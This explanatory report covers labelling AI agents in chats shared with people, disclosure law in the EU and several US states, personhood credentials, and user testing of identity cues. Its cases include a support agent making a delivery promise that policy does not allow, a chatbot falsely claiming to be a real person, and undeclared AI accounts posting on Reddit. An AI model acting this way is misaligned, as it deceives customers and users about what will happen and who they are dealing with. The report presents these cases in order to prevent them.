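| 11 | Promise that the driver will carry it upstairs | Agent | Oakway Support | Oakway bot (AI) |

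The second marking also adds the line "Martin has joined" across the thread before message 7, and "Martin has left, Oakway bot is replying" before message 11.

In message 6, Leila asks for a person because her mother is coming to stay on Friday. In message 8, she explains that her mother has just left hospital. In message 10, she asks whether the driver can bring the slat upstairs. The agent answers from a policy that covers furniture, but the slat is a spare part, and drivers leave spare parts at the door.

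Under the first marking, Leila knows from the greeting that she started with an agent and can tell from message 7 that somebody more sympathetic has taken over. She has no reason to think that this person has gone. She takes message 11 as a promise from someone who knows about her mother, so she thanks them in message 12 and tells her neighbour not to come round to help. When she complains the following week, Martin opens the thread and finds "Oakway Support" six times. He remembers arranging the delivery but isn't sure whether he also made the promise.

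The second marking lets Leila see that the agent wrote message 11, so she can ask Martin to confirm it. She may not ask, since people seem to trust a known machine about as much as a person, so Oakway should also stop the agent from making delivery promises without checking with staff. The marking still lets Martin see at once which message was wrong and who wrote it.

The mark on message 9 might make Martin seem a little less attentive, but few people mind whether a message about a delivery time sounds personal. He wrote the apology in message 7 himself. If he had used a draft for that too, the mark might have annoyed Leila. That risk is more a reason to write apologies by hand than to remove the mark.

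Six labels and two extra lines take up a lot of space on a phone screen. Oakway could save space by marking only the first message after each change of author, which would leave messages 3 and 5 unlabelled. That would work if Leila read the thread from the top, but if she forwarded message 5 to her mother, her mother would see a note about a five-day wait with no sign that an agent had written it.

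## Meeting disclosure laws and dealing with undeclared agents

Oakway might mark its messages just to avoid confusing Leila, but it may also have a legal duty to tell any customers in the European Union or certain American states when they are writing to a machine. These laws rely on honest operators to declare their agents, so a platform also has to deal with undeclared ones.

### The European duty to inform

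Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people who interact with it directly are informed that it is AI by their first interaction. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into use under their own name. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). A late amendment gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the content those systems generate, but it did not delay the duty to inform people.

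The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interprets the AI Act as requiring an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The label "AI bot, run by Hillside Clinic" meets both requirements, but "AI bot" alone meets only the first. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

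The provider has to ensure that people are informed, whoever deploys the system. Intercom's terms make businesses responsible for telling customers about Fin, but on this reading Intercom may still have a duty to ensure that customers are told. A business that modifies an existing system and puts it into service under its own name also becomes a provider. A platform that only carries messages from other people's agents has no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages it to preserve the agents' labels.

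One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but "first interaction" applies to each person separately, so the contractor who joined Priya's channel a month late would also need one. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as companion chatbots, health advice, complaints handling, and systems that interact with children or older people. An agent must also disclose what it is when someone asks or seems confused about it. Big sis Billie's claim to be real would have failed this requirement even if the opening notice had stayed on the screen.

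The guidelines also cover threads that mix people and agents. An AI-generated message needs disclosure unless a person has properly reviewed it and sent it as the main correspondent. Oakway would not have to mark message 9, which Martin checked and sent, but it would have to disclose that the agent wrote message 11. Labeling both messages "Oakway Support" would probably not be enough, even though the greeting had introduced the agent.

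### Cues that fail, and the "obvious" exception

The European Commission's guidelines list several cues that are not enough on their own, including a disclosure in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, the word "assistant", and a general statement that a website uses AI. "This system uses LLMs" also fails because it names a technology without explaining what it means for the user. The information must be hard to miss in normal use, so a label that appears only after someone opens a profile menu would probably fail too. The guidelines treat icons as a complement to words, which suggests that a robot picture needs a written label beside it.

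Providers need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission reads this exception as covering only cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. Its examples include a coding assistant available only to professional developers and an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify if people might take its replies for a human's, and a profile picture of a person makes it less obvious that any system is an AI. People who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one, which fits with how poorly people identified agents from their messages.

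An agent in a workplace channel is a harder case than an internal assistant. Someone who opens an internal assistant has chosen to use software. Staff may know that an agent is in the channel, as Google's teams did, but it posts among people's messages. A visible label takes little effort to add and avoids having to prove that the exception applies.

National authorities and, for some systems, the EU's AI Office enforce the duty. Anyone affected can complain. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

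### State laws in America

California has had a bot disclosure law since July 2019, but it covers little of what agents do. LegalFina's *Section § 17940* reproduces the text, which prohibits using a bot with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the activity does not come from a person, so an account that Martin shares with an agent might not count. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the law, but a committee held it in August 2025.

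The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It took effect in January 2026 and excludes bots used only for customer service. New York's law on AI companions, as reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), also excludes customer service systems and those a business uses only internally. Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots that deal with consumers in trade, so it is the most likely of these state laws to apply to a shop such as Oakway.

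| Law | Trigger | Timing | What the notice must convey | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, bots | Intent to mislead in connection with a sale or vote | Not specified | That the account is a bot | None in the law itself |
| California, companions | A reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | Not specified for adults | That the chatbot is artificially generated and not human | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, for someone it injures |
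| New York, companions | Any AI companion | At the start, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours | That the user is not communicating with a human | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Maine, consumer chatbots | A reasonable consumer may be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | Not specified | That the consumer is not dealing with a human | Penalties for unfair trade practices, up to $10,000 for an intentional violation |

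California's companion law does not explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test. The law firm Skadden suggests in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that companies may want to disclose even if they think most users will realise they are talking to a machine. New York avoids this uncertainty by requiring disclosure for every AI companion.

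New York's notice must be "clear and conspicuous" and either spoken or written, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025). A separate, stricter bill on the New York State Senate's website called for a fixed sentence in bold capitals of at least 16 points. The enacted law leaves the size and exact words to the operator. It also doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear whether someone who sends a few messages over an afternoon should get a reminder after three hours. It is uncertain whether reminders help people who already know they are using a chatbot.

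The cues below follow from the wording of each law, and a court could read them differently.

| Law | Likely to satisfy it | Unlikely to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | "AI bot, run by Hillside Clinic" in plain view from the first message | "Assistant", a verification badge, or a label hidden in a menu |
| California, bots | A readable "bot" label beside the name | A human name with a disclosure only in the terms of use |
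| California, companions | A prominent notice that the chatbot is artificial and not human | A role title such as "companion" |
| New York, companions | A sentence such as "You are not talking to a human", repeated on schedule | An icon, or one notice for a six-hour session |
| Maine, consumer chatbots | A prominent notice in the chat that no human is replying | A first name and portrait with a disclosure only on a help page |

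A single design for all five could combine a permanent label naming the operator with an opening statement that the agent is not human. A companion chatbot in New York would also need the three-hour reminder.

### New rules for children

California's companion chatbot law originally required operators to remind users they knew were minors that the chatbot was not human, at least every three hours. A law signed in September 2026 deletes that rule. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators from 1 July 2027 to give children a notice repeated "periodically during extended interactions", with no fixed interval. By default, children are limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Most California laws take effect on 1 January, so the old reminder may disappear six months before the new one begins.

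Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The rule against claiming to be human would not protect a confused 76-year-old, because it covers only what chatbots tell children.

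Oregon and Washington have also passed companion chatbot laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. An operator in several states will find it easier to disclose to everyone than to work out which users each law protects.

### Accounts without a label

A fraudster who wants an agent to pass as a landlord or a lonely widow has no reason to declare it. The fraudster may also benefit when other agents are labelled, because readers may then assume an unlabelled account belongs to a person.

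When some agents are labelled, an unlabelled account is more likely to belong to a person, but the missing label doesn't prove it. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 200 are agents. Without labels, a reader who knows nothing else should think there is a 20% chance that any given account is an agent. If 160 of the agents are labelled, 40 remain among the 840 unlabelled accounts, and the chance that an unlabelled account is an agent falls to about 5%. Those 40 may also be the most dangerous agents, since their operators include those with something to hide.

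Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested a version of this problem with pictures. They showed 12 invented posts to each of 877 Instagram users in Germany. Six posts had real news photographs, and six had images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

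Both labels made the labelled images less believable, by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27 standard deviations). People who had seen labels found unlabelled images slightly more believable, by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations). The 95% interval for this spillover runs from 0.014 to 0.100 standard deviations, so it was probably real but small.

The spillover estimate combines real photographs with unlabelled AI images. Belief in real photographs rose by a statistically significant 0.024, while belief in unlabelled AI images, which would correspond to undeclared agents, rose by a non-significant 0.011. The difference between the two was not significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the study was too small to settle the matter. The study therefore provides some evidence that labels make other pictures seem more authentic, but does not establish that they make unlabelled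 AI images more believable.

The same figures show roughly when partial labelling is worthwhile. If a platform labels a share *c* of AI images, labelling lowers average belief in those images as long as the reduction on labelled images outweighs the increase on the rest. The two balance when:

0.092 × *c* = 0.019 × (1 − *c*)

This gives a *c* of about 17%. The calculation uses the larger, combined spillover and assumes that it stays the same whatever share of images is labeled, although the experiment tested only one share. It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but a small average improvement would do little to offset the harm if an undeclared agent emptied someone's savings.

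Chat accounts differ from these images. The researchers asked participants whether an event had happened, not whether a person had posted the picture, and they blurred the account names and profile pictures. Participants were 31 on average and skilled at using the internet. They saw each post once, whereas people in a chat can get to know someone over months. The effect on accounts could be larger or smaller, and measuring it would require an experiment that varies the labels on the accounts themselves.

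One possible remedy is to mark authentic items as well. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, in which warnings on some false headlines made unmarked ones more believable. Adding "verified" marks to some headlines removed that effect. A "human-made" mark might do the same for pictures, but the German experiment didn't test one.

### Detection by the platform

A platform can look for undeclared agents using evidence that readers lack, such as when an account was created, how it connects and how many strangers it contacts. This evidence can be useful even when encryption prevents the platform from reading the messages. Machine-readable marks may also help if the software's provider adds them and they survive in the text.

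Even an accurate detector can flag more people than agents, because most accounts on an ordinary platform belong to people. Suppose a platform has 100,000 unlabelled accounts, of which 1,000 are agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It will flag 900 agents and 990 people. Botometer's mistakes show that this problem also occurs in practice.

A platform should therefore use a detector's result to decide which accounts to examine, and should not immediately label a flagged account a "bot" in public. It could temporarily limit how many strangers the account can message and ask the holder to explain. Someone flagged for typing fast or using assistive software then has a chance to correct the mistake before their friends see a label. When the risk is high, such as when an account asks hundreds of tenants for deposits, the platform may have to act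 before it is certain.

Undeclared agents can go unnoticed for months. In 2025, the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that University of Zurich researchers had used AI to post more than 1,700 comments there without telling members. Reddit's chief executive then announced plans to use outside services to check that some users were human. This reverses the usual approach by making people prove they are human instead of making operators disclose their agents.

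### How personhood credentials work

A personhood credential digitally proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in a 2024 paper, *Personhood Credentials*. An issuer, such as a government or a private organisation, grants the credential, and other services accept it.

The issuer first checks that an applicant is a person who does not already have one of its credentials. It might use an identity document, an in-person meeting or a biometric scan. It then gives the applicant one credential, which their phone stores with a secret key.

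When the person joins a messaging platform, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that the person holds a valid credential from the issuer without revealing anything else. The platform learns neither the person's name nor which credential they hold, and the issuer does not learn which platform they joined.

The platform also receives a code that is unique to that credential on that platform. If the same person tries to open a second account, the code will match and the platform can refuse. Other platforms receive different codes, so they cannot compare records to track the person across platforms.

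A credential therefore limits how many accounts one person can open, which helps against someone trying to run thousands of agents. The limit applies per issuer, so a person with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts on a platform that accepts them all. A credential does not prove that the holder is honest, competent or even the person in the profile picture.

The credential also doesn't prove that its holder wrote a message. A verified person can connect an agent to their account and let it answer their friends, as some Telegram users do. Requiring a fingerprint before each message would show that the person was present when it was sent, but they could still approve an agent's draft without reading it. A badge based on the credential should therefore read "held by a verified person" rather than "human", with a separate mark on messages from the agent.

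Adler and colleagues also suggest that a person could use a credential to vouch for an agent, to show others that a real person is behind it. The European Commission mentions a similar use for the EU's digital identity wallets, which can hold proof of an agent's identity and of what it is authorised to do. With such proof, a customer could check that an agent negotiating for Hillside Clinic had the clinic's permission.

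### Trials and objections

The best-known attempt at proof of personhood is World, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. It photographs people's irises to check that each person registers only once. In 2025 Match Group, which owns the dating app Tinder, announced a trial of World's credential with Tinder users in Japan. Dating apps are a sensible place to start because users care a lot about whether a match is a person, and many already expect some checks. But the trial would not show whether people would accept the same checks to join a neighbourhood chat.

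Privacy is the most serious objection. Zero-knowledge proofs protect people when they use a credential, but the issuer may still collect sensitive data when it checks them before issuing the credential. In March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting personal data there, at least temporarily. Identity documents carry risks too. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed photos of government IDs that about 70,000 users had submitted in appeals about their age.

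Supporters can reply that an issuer need not keep the documents or scans after the check, and that one careful issuer is safer than dozens of platforms each collecting passports. This is a good reason to prefer credentials to uploading an ID to every app, but people still have to trust the issuer to delete the data. Dissidents and others who would be in danger if someone linked them to an account may reasonably refuse to take that risk.

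Some people would be unable to get a credential. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and others cannot travel to a scanner or use a smartphone. Having several issuers with different methods would help, as would letting existing members vouch for someone. But each added route makes it easier for one person to collect several credentials, so a platform has to choose how strictly to enforce the limit of one per person.

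Someone also has to pay for the scanners, the staff who check documents and the help desk for people who lose their phones. Sharing a credential across many services spreads this cost, and a large platform might save money on fighting fraud. A club with forty members would gain little, because the members can vouch for one another.

### The case for marking machines

Labeling AI agents puts the burden on the people who run them. A company that can build an agent can also label it, whereas verifying humans requires every ordinary user to prove something about themselves. With labeling, people don't have to submit documents or scans, and they can still use pseudonyms.

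Unlike credentials, labels can also distinguish an agent's messages from Martin's in a shared thread. Laws increasingly require labels, and a platform that issues bot accounts can apply them automatically.

Dishonest operators can choose not to declare their agents. But most agents people meet at work or in customer service belong to organisations that can be fined or lose customers, so they have a reason to comply. Labelling these agents prevents many ordinary mistakes, such as Leila's, even if it does nothing to stop a fraudster.

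### The case for marking people

Marking people doesn't rely on dishonest operators to label their agents. A fraudster can simply leave out a bot label, but would need a separate credential to mark each new account as human. If agents outnumber people on a platform, marking the people may also be simpler than tracking every agent.

A credential can also protect people from suspicion. Someone mistaken for a machine, as often happened in Yan and colleagues' group chats, could use it to prove they are human without sending anyone a photograph of their passport. Pennycook's experiment with "verified" marks also suggests that marking authentic accounts might stop unlabelled ones from gaining unearned credibility.

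This approach depends on readers noticing when the mark is missing, and people rarely noticed when a company's name was missing in web browsers. Readers may also conclude that anyone without a credential is a machine, including people who could not get one or chose not to. The platform can reduce both problems by acting on the credential. For example, it could limit how many strangers an unverified account can contact, without showing anything beside the names of people in existing chats.

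### Choosing for a particular channel

In a workplace, an administrator already knows who the employees are, so the useful step is to label every agent and prevent staff from removing the labels. A personhood credential would add little, because the usual risk is that someone forgot to label an agent with a service account.

On a public rental site, a false landlord can take deposits from many tenants in an afternoon. The site could label declared agents, require proof of personhood or of a registered business before an account can request money, and detect accounts that contact unusually many tenants. People who only want to ask about a flat would not need to prove anything. The site should still warn tenants that a verified landlord may be dishonest and may be using an agent to reply.

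A support group for people leaving violent partners should rely less on identity credentials, because members may have good reasons not to give an issuer any documents, and a leak could put them in danger. The group can ban undeclared agents, label any that its organisers use, and have a moderator speak to each new member. A patient impostor might still get in, so members should also know not to share their address.

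## Testing whether users keep track

Much of the evidence on names, labels and badges comes from tweets, shop chatbots and web browsers, so a team should test its own channel before relying on it. A simple test compares two designs, A and B, that differ only in their identity cues. Agents in both designs should have the model, instructions and permissions that the team plans to launch. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 documented incidents and concluded that the same model can fail differently on the same task, depending on how much it does between one point of human involvement and the next.

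### An ordinary task

The test channel contains both people and agents, and each user has a task, such as ordering food and equipment for an open day. Neither the invitation nor the instructions mention identifying anyone, because users who know the test's purpose will look harder than they normally would.

Security researchers have long used this approach. In *Revealing the Hidden Effects of Phishing Emails* (2023), participants played a personal assistant sorting the boss's inbox into folders. They weren't asked to mark each email as phishing or not until they went through the same emails a second time. Bentham's Gaze's *Moving towards security and privacy experiments for the real world* (2016) describes a study whose participants thought they were trying out a tool for summarising academic papers, while the researchers watched how they reacted to download warnings.

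Team members can post the human messages live from a script. They should not know which design a user is seeing, or they might unconsciously help users of the design they prefer. Some messages should come from an agent for half of the users and from a person for the other half. Otherwise users might recognize the agents by their writing style, and the test would measure the wording instead of the cues.

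### When to measure

| Moment | What users do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Judge each account soon after seeing its first message | Noticing |
| A day later | Judge who sent earlier messages, shown without names, pictures or labels | Remembering |
| A week later | The same | Remembering for longer |
| When an order needs approval | Go ahead or wait for a person | Applying |

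Users who are asked about identity at first contact learn what the test is about, and they may then watch for agents and remember them better. Each user should therefore answer identity questions at only one of the three times, chosen at random.

Zindulka and colleagues offer a template for the memory test. They invited participants back after six days and gave them 48 hours to respond, and only six of the 200 participants missed the deadline. Before the test, they asked participants to guess the study's purpose, which shows who might have prepared. Participants wrongly recognised 39% of the decoy sentences about a familiar problem, but only 18% of those about a new one. Decoy messages in a channel test should therefore concern the same open day, or users will reject them too easily.

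The team should score answers for accuracy rather than rely on how sure users feel. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study overestimated their own accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. After the memory test, users can judge the same messages again with the cues restored, to see whether a label that stays on a message makes up for what they have forgotten.

To test behaviour, the instructions can include a rule that any order above £200 needs a person's approval. The rule should be listed with others about budgets and delivery dates so that it doesn't stand out. A person approves one large order, and an agent replies "Looks good, go ahead" to another. A user who keeps track places the first order and waits on the second. The test needs both orders because a cautious user who always waits would handle the second correctly without keeping track.

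When users return, the session should start with the approvals, before any identity questions. If someone acts on the agent's approval, the team can then ask who sent it and whether an agent's approval counts. A user who names the agent and knows that its approval doesn't count has failed to apply what they knew, while one who names a colleague either never noticed that the sender was an agent or forgot.

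### Assigning users and recording answers

Testers should also assign users to designs at random. If users choose for themselves, the more careful ones may pick the design with more labels, which would make that design look better than it is.

Borges and Gill propose experiments in which each person would instead use several versions of the same agent. This keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, but users who have answered identity questions about design A will be looking for agents when they use design B.

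Two of their suggestions are still useful. The first is to vary the markers systematically to find out which cue makes the difference, although a team that only has to choose between two finished designs can skip this. The second is to measure behaviour and self-report in the same people, because someone who describes an agent as a tool may still expect it to acknowledge them as a friend would. The team should record social treatment of the agent separately from mistakes about its identity, because a user who calls the agent "she" but waits for a person's approval has still kept track of which one is the agent.

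Borges and Gill also expect the shift from tool to entity to be stronger in people who built the agent. Builders are unsuitable for this test because they already know which account is the agent.

Users should be able to answer "not sure". Otherwise, those who don't know have to guess, and the team will count their guesses as beliefs. Answering "not sure" about an agent doesn't count as correct, but the team should report it separately from "person", because a user in doubt may ask before acting.

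Each user also needs to judge enough agents and people. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, each participant judged two teammates. d′ would be infinite when a rate is 0 or 1, so in those cases their formula adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Someone who judged one agent and one person could therefore score only −1.35, 0 or 1.35. With four agents, five hit rates are possible, which is still too coarse to rank individuals but gives a much better average for each design.

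### Consent and debriefing

Users have to consent without learning exactly what the test measures. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) describes a study in which 67 bank customers did banking tasks while warning signs appeared. The consent form told them that researchers would observe their actions, but not that the researchers were interested in passwords. The team's strictest rule was to deceive participants only into thinking they were less secure than they really were.

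For a channel test, the same rule means that no agent may claim to be a person and that nobody's own money or private data may be at stake. The consent form should mention that the team will record and analyse messages. Borges and Gill first asked group members for consent to take part in the research, and later had to ask separately for permission to use their chats.

After a user's last session, the team explains what it measured and which accounts were agents. *Empirical Research Methods in Usable Privacy and Security* (Distler, Fassl and colleagues, 2023) recommends letting people withdraw from a study after such a debriefing. Coworkers who share an office should hear the explanation on the same day, so that nobody reveals the purpose to those still waiting for the week-long test.

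A workplace may want to test its own staff without warning them. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) did this with simulated phishing emails at a company whose employees knew in general that such tests took place. The researchers acknowledged that some employees might lose trust in the company. An employer could reduce that risk by announcing that it sometimes tests channel designs, without giving dates.

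### Older people, teenagers and people with cognitive impairment

A design can test well on average and still fail someone like Wongbandue. Yan and colleagues recruited only people aged 18 to 65, and 61 of Schechter's 67 participants were students. Distler and colleagues found that studies in their field rarely included older adults, minors or people with disabilities. They also warn that people who take paid online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than average.

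The team should deliberately recruit people from each of these groups and report each group's results separately. It should compare designs A and B within each group, because a design that is harder for older people than for younger people may still work better for older people than the other design.

Testing teenagers requires special approval from an ethics board, and the task has to make sense to them. Researchers could use a school channel to test whether pupils wait for a teacher's answer before changing their plans for a trip.

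People with cognitive impairment may need shorter sessions, a simpler consent form and a companion they trust. A test after a week might mainly measure their general memory, so the team should also ask what the messages were about. If users remember a message but not that an agent sent it, a mark on the message might help. If they have forgotten both, the team learns more from watching them use the channel.

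### Why "Did you see the label?" is a weak test

Asking people whether they saw a label is easy, but some will remember one that was never there. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of the participants who saw no AI label later reported seeing one. If half of a channel's users report seeing its label, and those who missed it report seeing it at that same rate, only about 29% actually saw it. This is the same calculation used for the state-media tags.

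The question also measures whether users remember the label, but the team needs to know whether they can identify the sender. Almost everyone who saw the label in that experiment remembered it, so this question would have made the labelled version look far better than the unlabelled one. It would have missed that participants knew they had talked to a chatbot with or without the label, and that the label did not change how they responded. The chatbot shifted opinions on the policy it was arguing for by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 with it.

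People who miss a label also need to stay in the results. The eye-tracking study *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) excluded six of its 40 participants because they had not noticed or read a disclosure in at least one session. That makes sense when studying how a disclosure affects its readers, but a team comparing two channels would be excluding the failures it wants to count.

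### An invented comparison

The figures in this example are invented. A channel has 36 people and 4 agents. At first contact, 60 users judge every account under design A and another 60 do so under design B.

| Result | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Agents missed, out of 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| People taken for machines, out of 36 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
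| All "machine" judgments | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Share of "machine" judgments that are wrong | 33% | 56% |

The counts are averages per user. Under design A, a user correctly identifies 0.90 × 4 = 3.6 agents and mistakes 0.05 × 36 = 1.8 people for agents. Design A is better because its users miss a third as many agents and misjudge half as many people.

Yet even under design A, a third of the accounts that users take for machines belong to people (1.8 out of 5.4). The false alarm rate is low, but people outnumber agents nine to one. In a channel with 20 people and 20 agents, the same hit and false alarm rates would produce 18 correct "machine" judgments and one wrong one, an error rate of about 5%. A test with equal numbers would make the design look more dependable than it is in a channel with few agents. If the team wants no more than a tenth of "machine" judgments to be wrong in the real channel,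 the false alarm rate has to fall to about 0.011. Clearer marks on people's accounts might help.

A single score is not always enough to choose between designs. Suppose design C has a more prominent label that raises the hit rate to 0.95 but makes users suspicious of everyone, with a false alarm rate of 0.15. Its d′ of 2.7 is slightly lower than design A's. Users would miss only 0.2 agents but mistake 5.4 people for agents. That might be acceptable in a channel where agents can move money, but probably not in a support group, where a false accusation could drive someone away.

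The team also has to consider how much of the difference could be due to chance. With 60 users per design, the gap of 0.20 in hit rates has a 95% margin of error of about 0.07 if all the judgments are independent. One user's four answers are likely to resemble each other, and if they always matched, the margin would be about 0.14. Design A's lead is larger than either margin. With 15 older users per design, the margins are about 0.14 and 0.28, so the team might be unable to tell which design works better for older users. Testing at first contact, after a day and after a week also takes three times as many people, or 360 for two designs.

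### From the test to real use

Tests like this may exaggerate how careless users are. Schechter and colleagues removed a picture that customers had chosen to help them recognise their bank's real website, and 23 of 25 people using their own accounts still entered their passwords. Participants playing a role with invented accounts behaved less securely overall than those using their own. andrewpatrick.ca's *Commentary on new usable security research* argues that the experiment overestimated real-world failures because the researchers had neglected how taking part in research affects behaviour. Someone who has agreed to help a researcher may continue in order to finish the task. If this affects both designs equally, the comparison between them still holds, but the team should not treat the error rates as forecasts.

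A trial with real users can check the result. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) first used role-play with 425 people to test many conditions, then tested 488 others with a deceptive email in a real-world setting. A team could likewise use the test channel to discard weak designs, then try the best two with real users.

A large platform can test this without asking anyone to perform a task. In their Chrome experiment, Thompson and colleagues hid companies' names from a random 1% of users and compared them with another 1% over two weeks. A messaging platform should assign whole channels instead of individuals, since members of the same channel talk to each other and may share screenshots.

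The ethics differ too. Thompson's team expected that hiding a reassuring name would, at most, make people more cautious on genuine websites, but hiding an agent's label could make them less cautious and would break the law in some places. A live trial should therefore compare two adequate labels, so that every group sees one.

### Signs of failure after launch

After launch, the team can watch for signs that users have lost track.

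| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Users ask whether the agent is real | The cues leave them in doubt | What was on the screen when they asked |
| A request gets no useful answer after the agent replies | Colleagues assumed that a person was dealing with it | Whether the reply count showed who had replied |
| Users send the agent private matters by mistake | They confused two chats or misjudged who could read them | Whether the agent's name or picture resembles a colleague's |
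| Someone quotes an agent's promise as a colleague's | They forgot or never noticed who wrote it | Whether the mark survived quoting and forwarding |

A rise in questions about whether the agent is real may mean that a new label has made people think about it, which is better than never wondering. The team should divide each of these counts by the number of conversations, or a growing channel will seem to be getting worse.

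Requests that only an agent has answered are fairly easy to find automatically. Many of the people who posted them will have been satisfied with the agent's answer, so the team can ask a sample of them whether they got what they needed. Private messages are harder, since searching for them would be another intrusion. Counting deletions, reports and corrections such as "sorry, wrong chat" is safer.

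Controls that users apply themselves provide another clue. Qadri and colleagues describe how Google's teams could add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug report to stop Team Agent from reading it. Frequent use of such a tag shows that people remember the agent is there, though it may also mean they are uncomfortable with it.

The team should keep its own records of failures rather than rely on public databases of AI incidents, because Wang and colleagues found that these databases describe the interaction between people and agents inconsistently. For each failure, the team should record what the reader saw (including the device and any notification), who they thought had written the message, what they did next and whether anyone could undo it. It should also take reports from people who never chose to use the agent, since some of the incidents Wang and colleagues collected harmed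 people who had never used the system. If most reports come from phones, for example, the label may be missing from notifications. The team can then fix that and repeat the test on a phone.
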